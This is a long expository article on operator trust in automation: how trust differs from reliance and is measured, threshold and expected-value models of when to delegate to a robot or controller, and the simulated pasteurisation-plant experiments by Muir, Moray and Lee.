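# How operators decide to delegate to autonomous assistants: trust thresholds and simulations

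## What it means to delegate on trust

An operator must decide whether to delegate to an autonomous assistant when, for example, a search robot keeps returning to rooms it has already searched. The operator can let the robot plan its own route or steer it by hand. Steering gets the robot into the unexplored rooms sooner, but it takes effort and leaves the other robots unwatched. *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust* (Gao, Clare and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar case, in which participants in a simulated rescue mission complained that the route planner sent their robots back to rooms they had already searched.

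The operator is the person responsible for a task who can do it by hand or give it to a machine. An autonomous assistant is a robot, automatic controller or software agent that can carry out the task without step-by-step commands. To delegate a task is to hand over both the work and the decisions it involves. For example, an operator searching a building with a robot might choose each room and let the robot drive there. This operator has delegated the driving but still directs the search.

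Some operators take over from a robot after two wasted trips, and others only after ten. A common explanation is that they trust the robot to different degrees. Threshold models express this as a rule that the operator delegates when trust, or trust minus confidence in their own skill, is above a certain level, called the trust threshold. In a computer simulation, artificial operators follow this rule, or a smoother version of it, through many decisions so that researchers can see what it leads to. Whether artificial operators behave like real ones is a harder question, and the answer depends first on what "trust" means.

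### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and leaves that individual vulnerable. Many later studies use this definition. The agent may be a person or a machine. In the search, the operator is uncertain what the robot will do in rooms the operator cannot see, and is vulnerable because the team will miss victims if the robot does badly. An operator who could see the whole building, or who lost nothing by a bad search, would not need to trust the robot.

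Reliance is the observed use of the assistant, such as when a log file records that the operator left the robot alone. Lee and See place trust and reliance at different points in a chain taken from Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Suppose the operator sees the robot enter the same corridor for the third time, thinks less of its planner and means to take over, but first has to help a second robot that is stuck on a staircase. The first robot goes on searching by itself, so the log records reliance even though the operator's trust is low.

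An operator may also trust the planner without relying on it, for example by taking the controls because a colleague has just radioed the position of a victim. Lee and See add that the operator may lack the time to engage the automation, or that the effort of engaging it may outweigh the benefit. Research on AI advice also separates trust from reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure the two, notes that people may have to rely on a system that they do not trust highly.

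Even without time pressure, operators who trust an assistant equally can rely on it differently because they differ in self-confidence, the belief in their own ability to do the task by hand. Suppose two operators both think a robot's planner is poor and would give it the same trust rating. One drives robots well and takes over. The other knows they tend to get robots stuck in doorways, so they leave the robot to its bad route. A researcher who saw only the log would conclude that the second operator trusts the robot more.

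Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model of trust in organisations, also widely used, draws the line differently from Lee and See. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* that this definition makes trust an intention, and that many questionnaires mix questions about the attitude with questions about the intention. The choice of definition matters a good deal for threshold models. If trust already means being willing to hand over the search, then "she delegated because she trusted it" says little more than that she did what she was willing to do. If trust is an attitude, a model still has to explain how it leads to delegation, and a threshold is one proposed explanation.

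### Overtrust, undertrust and calibration

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the assistant can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the assistant's capabilities, as when an operator assumes that a robot has covered a floor when it has only circled two rooms. Lee and See use "distrust" for trust that falls short of those capabilities, while others call it "undertrust". An example is an operator who drives the robot by hand through a floor that its planner handles well.

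Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the usual terms for the corresponding behaviour. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms are a common cause of it. They also used the term abuse for designers and managers automating functions without regard for the effect on human performance. Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so lost some of their benefits.

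Overtrust can lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but misuse and disuse can also have other causes. A crew may fail to intervene because it trusts the system too much or because it missed the signs of a fault. Operators may switch off a good controller because they doubt it or because they are confident in their own ability to control the system manually.

Besides whether operators trust too much or too little, Lee and See consider the resolution and specificity of their trust. Resolution is how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor if the operator's trust barely changes when the planner goes from excellent to useless. Specificity can be functional or temporal. With functional specificity, the operator might trust the robot's obstacle avoidance but distrust its route planning, rather than have one opinion of the whole machine. With temporal specificity,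 trust follows the robot's capability from moment to moment, for instance falling when smoke fills the corridor and recovering when it clears. A model that gives each operator a single number for trust cannot represent functional specificity.

Calibration is also difficult to assess in practice because it compares trust with reliability, and the two are rarely measured in the same unit. An operator who rates trust at 60 out of 100 is not claiming that the robot will succeed 60 per cent of the time, so an 80 per cent success rate does not prove undertrust. It is usually safer to check whether trust rises when the robot gets better and falls when it gets worse.

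Well-calibrated trust is not enough to decide whether to delegate, because the operator must also compare the planner with the alternative. Suppose the planner finds 60 per cent of the victims in the time available, and the operator, driving by hand, would find 50. The operator should still delegate, even after correctly judging the planner to be mediocre. Operators therefore need to calibrate their judgement of their own skill as much as their trust in the planner.

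### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so nobody can observe it directly. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) identifies thirty measures in use and sorts them into self-reports, behaviour, and physiological signals such as heart rate and brain activity.

The simplest self-report measure of trust is a questionnaire. The most popular published one, by Jian and colleagues, has twelve items, some about reliability and integrity and others about deception and harm. It treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, though some researchers doubt that they form a single scale. Critics have also found that it skews answers towards the positive. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that McGrath and colleagues have since validated a twelve-item trust scale for current AI applications and developed a three-item version.

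Kohn and colleagues found that researchers use scales they made up themselves more often than any published questionnaire. These scales are often a single question, such as "how much do you trust this system?". A single question is quick and may be adequate, but results from home-made scales are hard to compare across studies. For studying delegation, the most useful short form is a pair of questions, one about trust in the automation and one about self-confidence in doing the same task by hand. Together they measure both quantities that many threshold models require, from the same person at the same time.

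The timing of a trust questionnaire matters as much as its wording. Operators can only fill in a long questionnaire during a break or after the task, when they are reporting from memory. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), a study of people working with a talking robot, acknowledges that its questionnaires, which participants filled in afterwards, may have missed changes in trust during the task. Researchers can address this by asking participants one question every few minutes as they work, or by having them indicate only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since the last report.

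Researchers can also summarize repeated ratings on a numerical scale as the area under the trust curve. If an operator gives ratings T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ at equal intervals Δt, the area is roughly (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) × Δt. Two operators may both end a 25-minute mission at 30 out of 100, though one lost faith in the robot in minute 3 and the other in minute 22. Their scores on a final questionnaire would be the same, but their areas would differ widely. However, each rating interrupts the operator's task and may change how they do it.

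Researchers can record behaviour without interrupting the operator. They can count interventions, in which the operator takes control from the robot, or the tasks that the operator hands over. They can also measure verification, in which the operator uses the robot's work but checks it, for example by looking through the camera images from a room that the robot has marked as clear. Kohn and colleagues also list how often people follow a system's advice and how long they take to decide. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) rejects self-reports as too intrusive for applied settings and lists the choice between manual and automatic control as one behaviour that can replace them.

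Kohn and colleagues still call the practice risky. Busy operators may rely on a machine because they have no attention to spare, and people tend to rely on themselves when the stakes are high. Stites and colleagues point out that, in a single decision, two people can both choose to rely on a system when only one of them thinks it trustworthy, and their behaviour would look identical.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that correlated trust with dependence, their word for reliance, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. People who trust automation more do not necessarily use it more, so a researcher cannot rank operators by trust simply by ranking them by use. Each person's own use may still rise and fall with their own trust, as most threshold models assume.

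### Why behaviour cannot both measure trust and be explained by it

Even if behaviour were a fairly good guide to trust, a theory of delegation still could not use trust inferred from behaviour to explain that same behaviour. Suppose a modeller assumes that an operator intervenes 20 × (1 − T) times an hour, where trust T runs from 0 to 1. The log shows 12 interventions in an hour, so the modeller calculates T = 0.4, then explains the 12 interventions by saying that trust was only 0.4. But 3 interventions would have given T = 0.85, and 18 would have given T = 0.1, and the explanation would have fitted just as well. No count from 0 to 20 can contradict the rule, because T is just the count expressed on another scale.

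The error is easy to miss when something other than trust affects how often an operator intervenes. An operator watching two dozen robots may have time for only 4 interventions, which gives T = 0.8 under the formula, but the same operator might rate their trust at 0.3 if asked directly.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made a general criticism of this kind about their own field. Their example was complacency, which investigators often blame when someone fails to monitor an automatic system. They argued that such explanations replace one label with another and cannot be falsified, and proposed that researchers focus less on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance. Their criticism applies to any study whose only evidence of trust is the behaviour that trust is meant to explain. It goes too far as a criticism of trust in general, because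 a trust rating given before a choice can disagree with that choice.

The rescue mission comes close to that. Gao and colleagues report workload ratings but no trust ratings. They inferred a loss of trust from interviews and from the operators' use of manual control. They built a model in which lower trust produces more manual control, and chose the trust settings for each group of operators to fit that group's data well. The interviews count as separate evidence, because many participants said outright that they could not trust the planner. But the interviews took place after the experiment, and they don't show how much an operator trusted the robots in minute 5 compared with minute 20.

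Definitions can introduce this circularity too. Kohn and colleagues write that delegating a task requires the user to trust the automation more than their own ability. This is a threshold rule, and as a hypothesis it may be right. But a researcher who uses it to measure trust makes it true by definition and can no longer test it on people's decisions to delegate.

Estimating trust from behaviour can still be useful, and some robots need such an estimate while they work. *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020) describes a model called OPTIMo that combines the robot's performance and failures with the operator's interventions into a running estimate of trust. The estimate can help a robot respond when its operator starts to undertrust it, and it doesn't need to explain trust to do so.

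The surest way to test whether trust explains operators' choices is to ask them how much they trust the assistant, then check whether their ratings predict what they choose. A researcher can also estimate trust from the first half of a mission and use the estimate to predict interventions in the second half. This is a proper test because the prediction can fail, but success would not show that the estimate measures trust. A settled habit of leaving robots alone could produce the same result.

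Laboratory experiments are best for separating causes, because the experimenter can collect trust ratings and choices separately and vary the assistant's reliability while keeping the workload the same. However, the stakes and training are limited to what a laboratory can provide. A simulation can show what follows from an assumed rule and whether that rule is enough to reproduce recorded behaviour, but a different rule might reproduce it equally well. Records from deployed systems show what operators do when the work and the consequences are their own, but without a measure of trust, they don't show why the operator took over.

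## The theory of the trust threshold

In the simplest threshold model, the operator delegates whenever trust T is above a fixed level θ:

delegate if T > θ

With the trust threshold θ at 0.6, an operator who trusts the search robot at 0.7 lets it plan its own route, and one who trusts it at 0.5 steers it by hand. The sociologist Diego Gambetta applied the idea to people in 1988, writing that when we call someone trustworthy, we mean they are likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, for us to consider cooperating with them. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, quote Gambetta and disagree with him about what trust is, but they accept that the choice needs a cut-off. It needs one because trust comes in degrees, while an operator either hands over the route or doesn't.

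A fixed level leaves out the operator's self-confidence, S. The obvious repair is to compare trust with it:

delegate if T > S

With trust at 0.6, an operator whose self-confidence is 0.8 takes over, and one whose self-confidence is 0.4 leaves the robot alone. In a more general version, the operator delegates if T − S > θ. An operator with a positive θ prefers to drive and hands over only to a clearly better planner, while one with a negative θ accepts a slightly worse planner, perhaps because driving is tiring. Some simulations use one value of θ for handing over and another for taking back control, which produces hysteresis.

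Driving lessons would show which rule an operator follows. If the lessons raise S and leave T unchanged, an operator who compares T with a fixed level will delegate as much as before, while one who compares T with S will delegate less.

### Marsh's cooperation threshold

Both rules treat θ as a fixed trait of the operator. In 1994 the computer scientist Stephen Marsh proposed a threshold that the decision-maker calculates for each task. He meant it for artificial agents deciding whether to cooperate with one another, but it applies easily to an operator and a robot. *And so, to Calculations*, a textbook chapter on trust models, presents the decision as two questions: how much trust you have in a situation, and how much you need.

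Marsh's measure of how much trust the operator has is called situational trust:

situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

Utility is what the operator stands to gain from the task. Importance is how much the task matters to the operator at that moment, and general trust is an estimate based on past dealings with the robot. Importance runs from 0 to 1, while utility and general trust can also be negative, down to −1. How much trust the operator needs is the cooperation threshold:

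θ = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust) × importance

The operator delegates if situational trust is above the threshold θ, which rises with risk and falls as the robot seems more competent or more trustworthy. For example, in a search with utility 0.8, importance 0.9 and general trust 0.7, situational trust is about 0.50. If the risk is 0.4 and the robot's competence is 0.8, the threshold is 0.4 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7) × 0.9 = 0.24, so the operator delegates. If weak floors in the building raise the risk to 1, the threshold rises to 0.60 and the operator steers the robot by hand.

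Importance multiplies both sides of this comparison. For a robot the operator already knows, it therefore cancels out, and the rule becomes:

delegate if utility × general trust × (competence + general trust) > risk

The left side is 0.84 in both buildings, however important the search is. This is odd, because Marsh added importance to capture something beyond utility. He recognised that an operator who wants a job done extremely well may demand more trust before delegating it, while one who needs it done quickly may settle for less. For urgent jobs, he offered a second formula that divides by importance instead of multiplying by it. Importance doesn't cancel in that version, and raising it makes delegation easier.

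Negative trust causes a worse problem. Suppose the robot's competence is 0.2, general trust is −0.7, and risk and importance are both 1. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (−0.5) = −2. With the same utility as before, situational trust is −0.56, which is above the threshold, so the operator hands a very risky task to a robot they distrust. Marsh noticed such cases, called them nonsensical and suggested that later work might take trust out of the threshold again. His earlier formula, risk ÷ competence × importance, gives a threshold of 5 here, which no amount of trust can reach. A modeller who borrows the 1994 formula should either keep trust positive or use the earlier one.

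Marsh also showed how two operators with the same history can reach different decisions. An optimist takes the highest trust value they remember from similar tasks, a pessimist takes the lowest, and a realist takes the average. If the remembered values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, with utility 0.8, competence 0.5 and risk 0.5, the optimist and the realist delegate but the pessimist does not. Memory is limited in this model, so an optimist's trust can drop sharply when their best experience with the robot passes out of memory, even if the robot has done nothing wrong since.

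The formula improves on the fixed level by adjusting to the task. But it has no term for how well the operator would do the job by hand, so it drops the comparison with self-confidence.

### Trust built from beliefs

Castelfranchi and Falcone, who worked at Italy's National Research Council, start a step earlier and ask what the operator must believe in order to trust the robot at all. Their degree of trust is a product:

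degree of trust = belief in opportunity × belief in ability × belief that the assistant will do it

Each belief has a strength between 0 and 1. For the search robot, opportunity means the corridors are passable and the radio works. Ability means the planner can find a sensible route. When the assistant has a mind, the strength of the belief that it will do the task is itself a product of two strengths, because the operator must believe both that it intends to act and that it will persist. A robot that has no intentions can still stop halfway, so for a machine this belief is closer to expecting it to behave predictably.

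Castelfranchi and Falcone restricted their 2000 paper to assistants with minds, although they allowed that the trusted party need not have one. In *Trust*, a later handbook chapter, they argue that people can also trust instruments and technologies. The theory has also been a starting point for robotics. In *Endowing Robots with Self-Modeling Abilities for Trustful Human-Robot Interactions*, Castelfranchi, Chella and colleagues programmed a small box-carrying humanoid robot to link each action to the beliefs it depends on, such as the battery level or whether the box has been dropped. When it fails, the robot can tell the human which condition was not met. The demonstration used code in place of the human's command, so it shows that a robot can give such reasons but not that people trust it more when it does.

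Because the theory multiplies the operator's confidence in three beliefs, a high degree of trust requires even higher confidence in each one. An operator with 0.9 confidence in each has a degree of trust of only 0.73. The formula also assumes that the beliefs are independent, which the same paper gives reason to doubt. An operator who thinks highly of a planner will probably also expect it to find a way around blocked corridors, and so rate its opportunities higher. Multiplying the two ratings then counts some of the same doubt twice.

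In this account, even an operator with a high degree of trust delegates only if they accept the remaining risk, and people differ in how much they accept. Castelfranchi and Falcone add a limit on acceptable damage. If a failure could cause more damage than this limit, the operator refuses to delegate, however unlikely the failure and however large the reward. Delegation must also be better than the alternatives, including giving the job to another assistant or doing it by hand.

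Separating trust from the acceptance of risk also helps explain overdelegation. One operator may hand over a floor because they believe the robot is better than it is. Another may judge the robot correctly and still hand it over because they accept too much risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone count both as overconfidence, but only the first operator has the miscalibrated trust that Lee and See describe. Showing the second operator the robot's true success rate would not change their decision, because they already know it.

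### The logit rule

A sharp threshold makes the operator perfectly consistent. With θ at 0.6, they always delegate at a trust of 0.61 and never at 0.59. Few people are so regular, and many models replace the step with an S-shaped curve, the logit choice rule:

probability of delegating = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(T − θ)))

When trust equals θ, the operator is equally likely to delegate or not. The decisiveness k sets how quickly the probability changes as trust moves away from θ. If trust is 0.1 above the threshold, an operator with k = 2 delegates 55 per cent of the time, one with k = 10 does so 73 per cent of the time, and one with k = 50 more than 99 per cent. To include self-confidence, a modeller replaces T with T − S.

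The curve does not show why the operator is inconsistent. They may misjudge their own trust from moment to moment, or respond to things the model leaves out, such as fatigue. They may also apply a sharp threshold that shifts slightly between decisions. If those shifts follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavy tails, the probability of delegating follows the logit rule exactly.

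Pooling the choices of different operators can produce the same curve. If a hundred operators each have a sharp threshold, and the thresholds range from 0.4 to 0.8 with most close to 0.6, the share who delegate rises with trust along a nearly smooth S-shaped curve. A modeller who fits one logit curve to the pooled choices will wrongly conclude that individual operators hesitate. Repeated choices by the same person at the same level of trust would reveal the mistake, because each operator would choose the same way every time.

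### The threshold a rational operator would use

Expected-value analysis can determine where θ should be, which none of these rules does. It weights each outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used it to decide whether a human or an automatic system should watch for faults. Their criterion requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the losses from wrong decisions and the gains from right ones, and the probability that a fault occurs.

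Whether the human or the automatic system should watch for faults can depend on how common faults are, even if both error rates stay the same. As an invented example, suppose a miss counts as a loss of 100 and a false alarm as a loss of 1. The automatic system misses 1 per cent of faults and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of normal cases, while the human misses 20 per cent and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent. If one case in a thousand is a fault, the average loss per case is about 0.10 with the automatic system and 0.03 with the human, so the human should watch. If one case in ten is a fault, the average losses are about 0.19 and 2.01, so the automatic system should watch.

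Sheridan and Parasuraman wrote for designers who can put numbers on these quantities. An operator during a mission has only beliefs, but can make the same comparison by treating trust as the probability that the robot will succeed and self-confidence as the probability that they will succeed manually.

Suppose that searching a floor successfully is worth 10 points and failing costs 10. The operator succeeds by hand with probability 0.8, and the effort of driving costs 1. Manual work is then worth

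0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5

If the robot succeeds with probability p, and delegating takes no effort, delegation is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is more than 5 when p is above 0.75, so the rational threshold is 0.75. That is slightly below the operator's own success rate because a rational operator accepts a slightly worse searcher to avoid the driving.

The same result holds for other numbers. Let success be worth G, failure cost L, manual effort cost c, and the probability of manual success be m. As long as a failure costs the same whoever causes it, delegation pays when

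p > m − c ÷ (G + L)

Replacing p with T and m with S gives the rule that compares trust with self-confidence, and the threshold for T − S is −c ÷ (G + L), or −0.05 in the example. So a rational operator would follow the comparison rule if driving took no effort and both kinds of failure caused the same loss. The threshold for p also rises almost one for one with the operator's skill. An operator who succeeds by hand only 60 per cent of the time should delegate to any robot with a success probability above 0.55.

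Delegated and manual failures often do different amounts of harm. An operator driving the robot notices at once when it tips over, but a robot searching alone may lie on its side for twenty minutes while the team believes it is covering the floor. Suppose a delegated failure has a payoff of −40 and a manual failure still has a payoff of −10. The expected payoff of delegation is now 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40, which is more than 5 only when p is above 0.90.

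An operator whose trust is 0.8 on both floors should therefore delegate the ordinary floor and do the costly one by hand. Doing either floor by hand is worth 5, while delegating is worth 6 on the ordinary floor and 0 on the costly one.

The increase comes more from the gap between the losses from assistant and manual failures than from the size of the loss itself. If a manual failure also meant a loss of 40, manual work would be worth −1 and the threshold would be only 0.78. High stakes are therefore a poor reason to keep a task when the operator's own mistakes would do just as much harm.

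A modeller can combine this calculation with the logit rule by making the probability of delegating depend on the difference in value between the two options. This difference is 20(T − 0.75) on the ordinary floor and 50(T − 0.90) on the costly one. The same change in trust therefore shifts the difference in value two and a half times as much on the costly floor, so the same operator looks more decisive there. A simulation that uses a single value of k on the trust scale for every task omits this effect.

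### Adding the option to check

The operator may also let the robot search and then verify its work. Suppose that checking costs 1.5 and catches every error, and that the operator then searches the floor again by hand. An undetected failure again costs 10. With probability p the robot succeeds, which is worth 10. Otherwise the operator falls back on manual work, which is worth 5. Verification is therefore worth

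10p + 5(1 − p) − 1.5 = 5p + 3.5

With a third option available, there are two thresholds instead of one. Manual work is best when the robot's success probability is below 0.3, the third option is best between 0.3 and 0.9, and full delegation is best above 0.9.

| Robot's success probability | Manual work | Verification | Full delegation | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 | 4.5 | −6 | Manual work |
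| 0.50 | 5 | 6 | 0 | Verification |
| 0.80 | 5 | 7.5 | 6 | Verification |
| 0.95 | 5 | 8.25 | 9 | Full delegation |

The operator whose trust is 0.8 was right to delegate the ordinary floor when the only alternative was to drive. Now they should let the robot search and then check the result. They should also give work to a robot they think will fail half the time, which neither earlier threshold allowed. A study that records only whether participants used the robot will count verification as reliance and put the threshold for reliance at 0.3, far below the level at which anyone should leave the robot unsupervised.

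The range in which checking is best shrinks as the cost of checking rises. At a cost of 3, it runs from 0.6 to 0.8. Above 3.75, checking is never the best choice, and the single threshold of 0.75 applies again. The range also shrinks when checks miss errors. If checking costs 1.5 but catches only 80 per cent of errors, it is best between about 0.56 and 0.88. Most of that change is at the lower end, because a less reliable robot makes more errors for the operator to miss. Experiments are needed to show whether people check as often as they should according to this calculation.

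### Is trust only a probability?

In the expected-value calculation, trust is the operator's estimate of the robot's chance of success. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that if trust is only this estimate, economists should drop the word and speak of risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that the word would then be unnecessary, but argue that trust is more than the estimate.

They argue, in part, that a bare probability cannot explain why some information changes it and other information doesn't. They imagine a father whose daughter is about to be walked home by a boy from her brother's school. He asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing, but not about his artistic talent or the colour of his car, which have no bearing on her safety. The father can tell which facts are relevant because he has a theory of what makes a person safe, and he derives the probability from that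 theory. Similarly, an operator can recognise that a change to the robot's map software matters for the search while a change of paint doesn't. Such news can change trust before the robot has done anything, so a model in which trust responds only to past successes and failures omits one source of trust.

They also argue that two assistants with the same overall chance of success can call for different responses. Suppose the operator gives one robot 0.9 for ability and 0.6 for opportunity, because its planner is good but rubble blocks many of the doors, and gives another 0.6 for ability and 0.9 for opportunity. The product is 0.54 for both. Clearing the doors would help the first robot much more than the second, which would benefit more from a better planner.

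A total can hide this sort of difference even when it combines separate scores. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function*, rated the members of a simulated team in a maze from 0 to 3 on each of four functions. Two members had the same total of 9, but one could gather tokens well and was little help to team-mates in trouble, while the other was good at helping but could not gather tokens at all. The totals gave no reason to choose one over the other, although the right choice for either job was obvious.

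These are good reasons to model the beliefs behind trust when the question is how trust changes or how to improve it, but they are weaker objections to using a probability for a single choice. If the operator can clear the doors, an expected-value calculation can include that option. Castelfranchi and Falcone also suggest that some people would delegate to one of two such assistants and not to the other even when the overall risk is the same. That may well be true, but they support this claim about behaviour with examples instead of data. Their own formula also reduces the beliefs to a single number before the operator decides.

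A limit on acceptable damage departs more sharply from expected value. On the floor where a delegated failure means a loss of 40, an operator who trusts the robot at 0.99 should delegate by expected value, which is 9.5 for delegation and 5 for manual work. An operator who refuses to risk any loss above 30 will keep the task even at 0.999. An experimenter could distinguish the two rules by making the robot steadily more reliable while keeping the possible loss the same, and seeing whether the operator ever delegates.

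### From the ideal operator to real ones

The derivation shows what an operator should do given certain beliefs and payoffs, but it is not evidence that operators do it. They may instead follow habit or copy a colleague, and many have never estimated the loss from an unnoticed failure. A trust rating is also not necessarily a probability of success, so researchers cannot directly compare a rating of 0.8 with a calculated threshold of 0.75.

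The theory is still testable when the exact threshold is unknown, because it predicts how choices should shift. Operators should delegate less if the robot's failures become more serious or if they become better drivers themselves, but their trust ratings of the robot should stay the same. If checking becomes easier, they should do less of the work by hand and leave less of it unchecked.

The trust ratings matter as much as the choices in these tests. Suppose researchers make the consequences of failure worse, and participants both delegate less and rate the robot as less trustworthy, although its performance has not changed. Their ratings would already reflect the higher stakes, so a model that also raised the threshold θ would count the same caution twice.

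## Experiments in simulated process plants

Much of the early evidence for trust thresholds came from experiments with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. From the late 1980s, the psychologist Neville Moray and his colleagues had people run the plant on a computer and decide how much of it to leave to automatic controllers. The researchers asked participants to rate their trust and separately recorded their use of the controllers.

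### The pasteurisation plant

*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments on a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant for a replication, and *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Lee, 2020) describes it in detail. Raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a valve, which sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat. Hotter milk is burnt and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the main vat. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the main vat run dry.

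The operator always controls the heater's steam by hand but can run the pump in manual or automatic mode. In manual mode, the operator types in a target flow rate. In automatic mode, the controller matches the pump to the flow of incoming milk.

The experimenters could make the pump run 10 per cent faster than requested or vary randomly around the target. They could also make its display wrong by similar amounts, with or without a fault in the pump. Combining three pump states with three display states gave nine versions of the plant, and each operator in the replication ran each version four times.

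After every run, the operators answered questions such as "To what extent do you trust the pump?" by marking a 100-millimetre line that ran from "none at all" to "extremely high". The computer recorded the share of time the pump spent in automatic mode and the number of manual changes to its rate. Because the rating came after the run, it could partly reflect what the operator had just done.

### Trust, use and monitoring

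Muir and Moray found that operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the work by hand when they didn't. Operators also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. Any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered their trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's output. This loss of trust may be reasonable, since a pump with a wrong display may well have other faults.

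Operators' distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions, but not to independent components. Faults in the pump had no significant effect on ratings of the three-way valve. In Lee and See's terms, trust was specific to a component but not to each of its functions, so a modeller could reasonably give each operator one trust value for the pump and another for the valve.

These experiments were very small. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) lists two correlations between trust and use from Muir and Moray, −0.16 and 0.71, each from six people. With one data point per person, a correlation from six people has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The correlation between trust and monitoring was −0.41, also from six people.

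Jieun Lee's replication gives weaker support for the link between trust and use of automatic control. Twelve male students took part, and the analysis covers the nine who kept the main vat from running dry. Across their 324 runs, trust correlated at 0.31 with time in automatic mode. But three people used only manual control and three used only automatic control, so their use of automation did not change with their trust. Much of the correlation therefore comes from differences between people.

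Faults also affected trust less in the replication. Average trust was 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with one that varied randomly, but pump faults had no significant overall effect. Muir and Moray had found that both display and pump faults affected trust.

The largest difference was in how much people used the automation. Operators in the replication left the pump in automatic mode 64 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent in the original. Jieun Lee suggests that people had become more used to automation, or that early difficulty with manual control had lowered their self-confidence. In interviews, participants said they chose automatic mode because they expected a better score from it. A modeller who had set θ to match the original operators would have badly underestimated how much the later ones used the automation.

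In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) reported that the replication did not reproduce Muir and Moray's account of how trust develops. In the original study, the best predictor of overall trust was at first faith that the pump would cope in future, then its dependability and finally its predictability. In the replication, dependability was the best predictor throughout. The two studies disagree about the sources of trust, but a threshold rule could hold under either account.

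### How trust recovers after a fault

Lee and Moray (1992) tracked trust from trial to trial in an experiment described in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021). Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which could run manually or automatically. They completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten for training, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after each trial. The researchers introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40.

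Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault. Lee and Moray described these changes with a "trust transfer function". Engineers use a transfer function to calculate how a system's output responds over time to a change in its input. Here the inputs were the plant's production and its faults, and the output was the operator's trust. In simplified form, a model of this kind is:

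trust now = a × trust on the last trial + b × production − c × fault + constant

The first term gives trust inertia. In an invented example where a is 0.6 and a single fault lowers trust by 2 points, trust will still be 1.2 points below its usual level on the next trial, about 0.7 below on the second, and about 0.4 below on the third. An operator with a fixed threshold could therefore take over because of the fault and stay in manual mode for several trials after the pump was working again.

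A lasting fault is harder to model. If this simple formula counted the fault again on every trial, it would predict that trust keeps falling towards a much lower level. Jieun Lee reports that in the 1992 experiment trust began to recover while the fault continued, although it did not return to its earlier level. Operators may have learned to work around the fault and restored some of the plant's production. A model needs to include this kind of adaptation, or a term that treats a new fault differently from a familiar one.

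Trust changed in response to faults, but it poorly predicted who used the automation. Patton lists three correlations between trust and use from this study of 18 people, all slightly negative (−0.17 to −0.23). After examining how their operators responded to the faults, Lee and Moray proposed that the choice to use the automation also depended on self-confidence in manual control.

### Comparing trust with self-confidence

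In his 1992 thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee tested this proposal in four experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant. In the second, he modelled operators' use of the plant's three automatic controllers by combining their ratings of trust and self-confidence with each operator's bias towards automatic or manual control. The model explained between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in use. The third experiment reproduced this result with different faults, and operators' biases matched their general attitudes to automation. In the fourth, operators checked the automation more often when they distrusted it.

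Lee and Moray published this comparison of trust and self-confidence in 1994, and later researchers adopted it as a rule of thumb. For example, *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin, 2016) cites it for the claim that people often choose not to use automation when their confidence in doing a task is greater than their trust in the automation.

John Lee used a time-series model, in which past values help to predict the present one. Its form can be simplified to:

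use now = p × use on the last trial + q × (T − S) + bias

Use is the share of time in automatic mode, and q sets how strongly the difference between trust and self-confidence affects it. The bias acts as a personal threshold. Suppose p is 0.7, q is 0.06 and the bias is 0.15. An operator whose trust and self-confidence stay equal will eventually use the controller half the time. With a bias of 0.21, the operator will reach the same level of use even if trust stays one point below self-confidence.

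The high share of variance explained is for the whole model, which includes past use and so will fit well whenever operators rarely switch, even if trust has little influence. Patton's average correlation between trust and use, weighted by sample size, was only 0.15, or about 2 per cent of the variance. Both figures can be right, because Patton looked at trust alone across different people, while John Lee followed the same people over time and added self-confidence, past use and bias.

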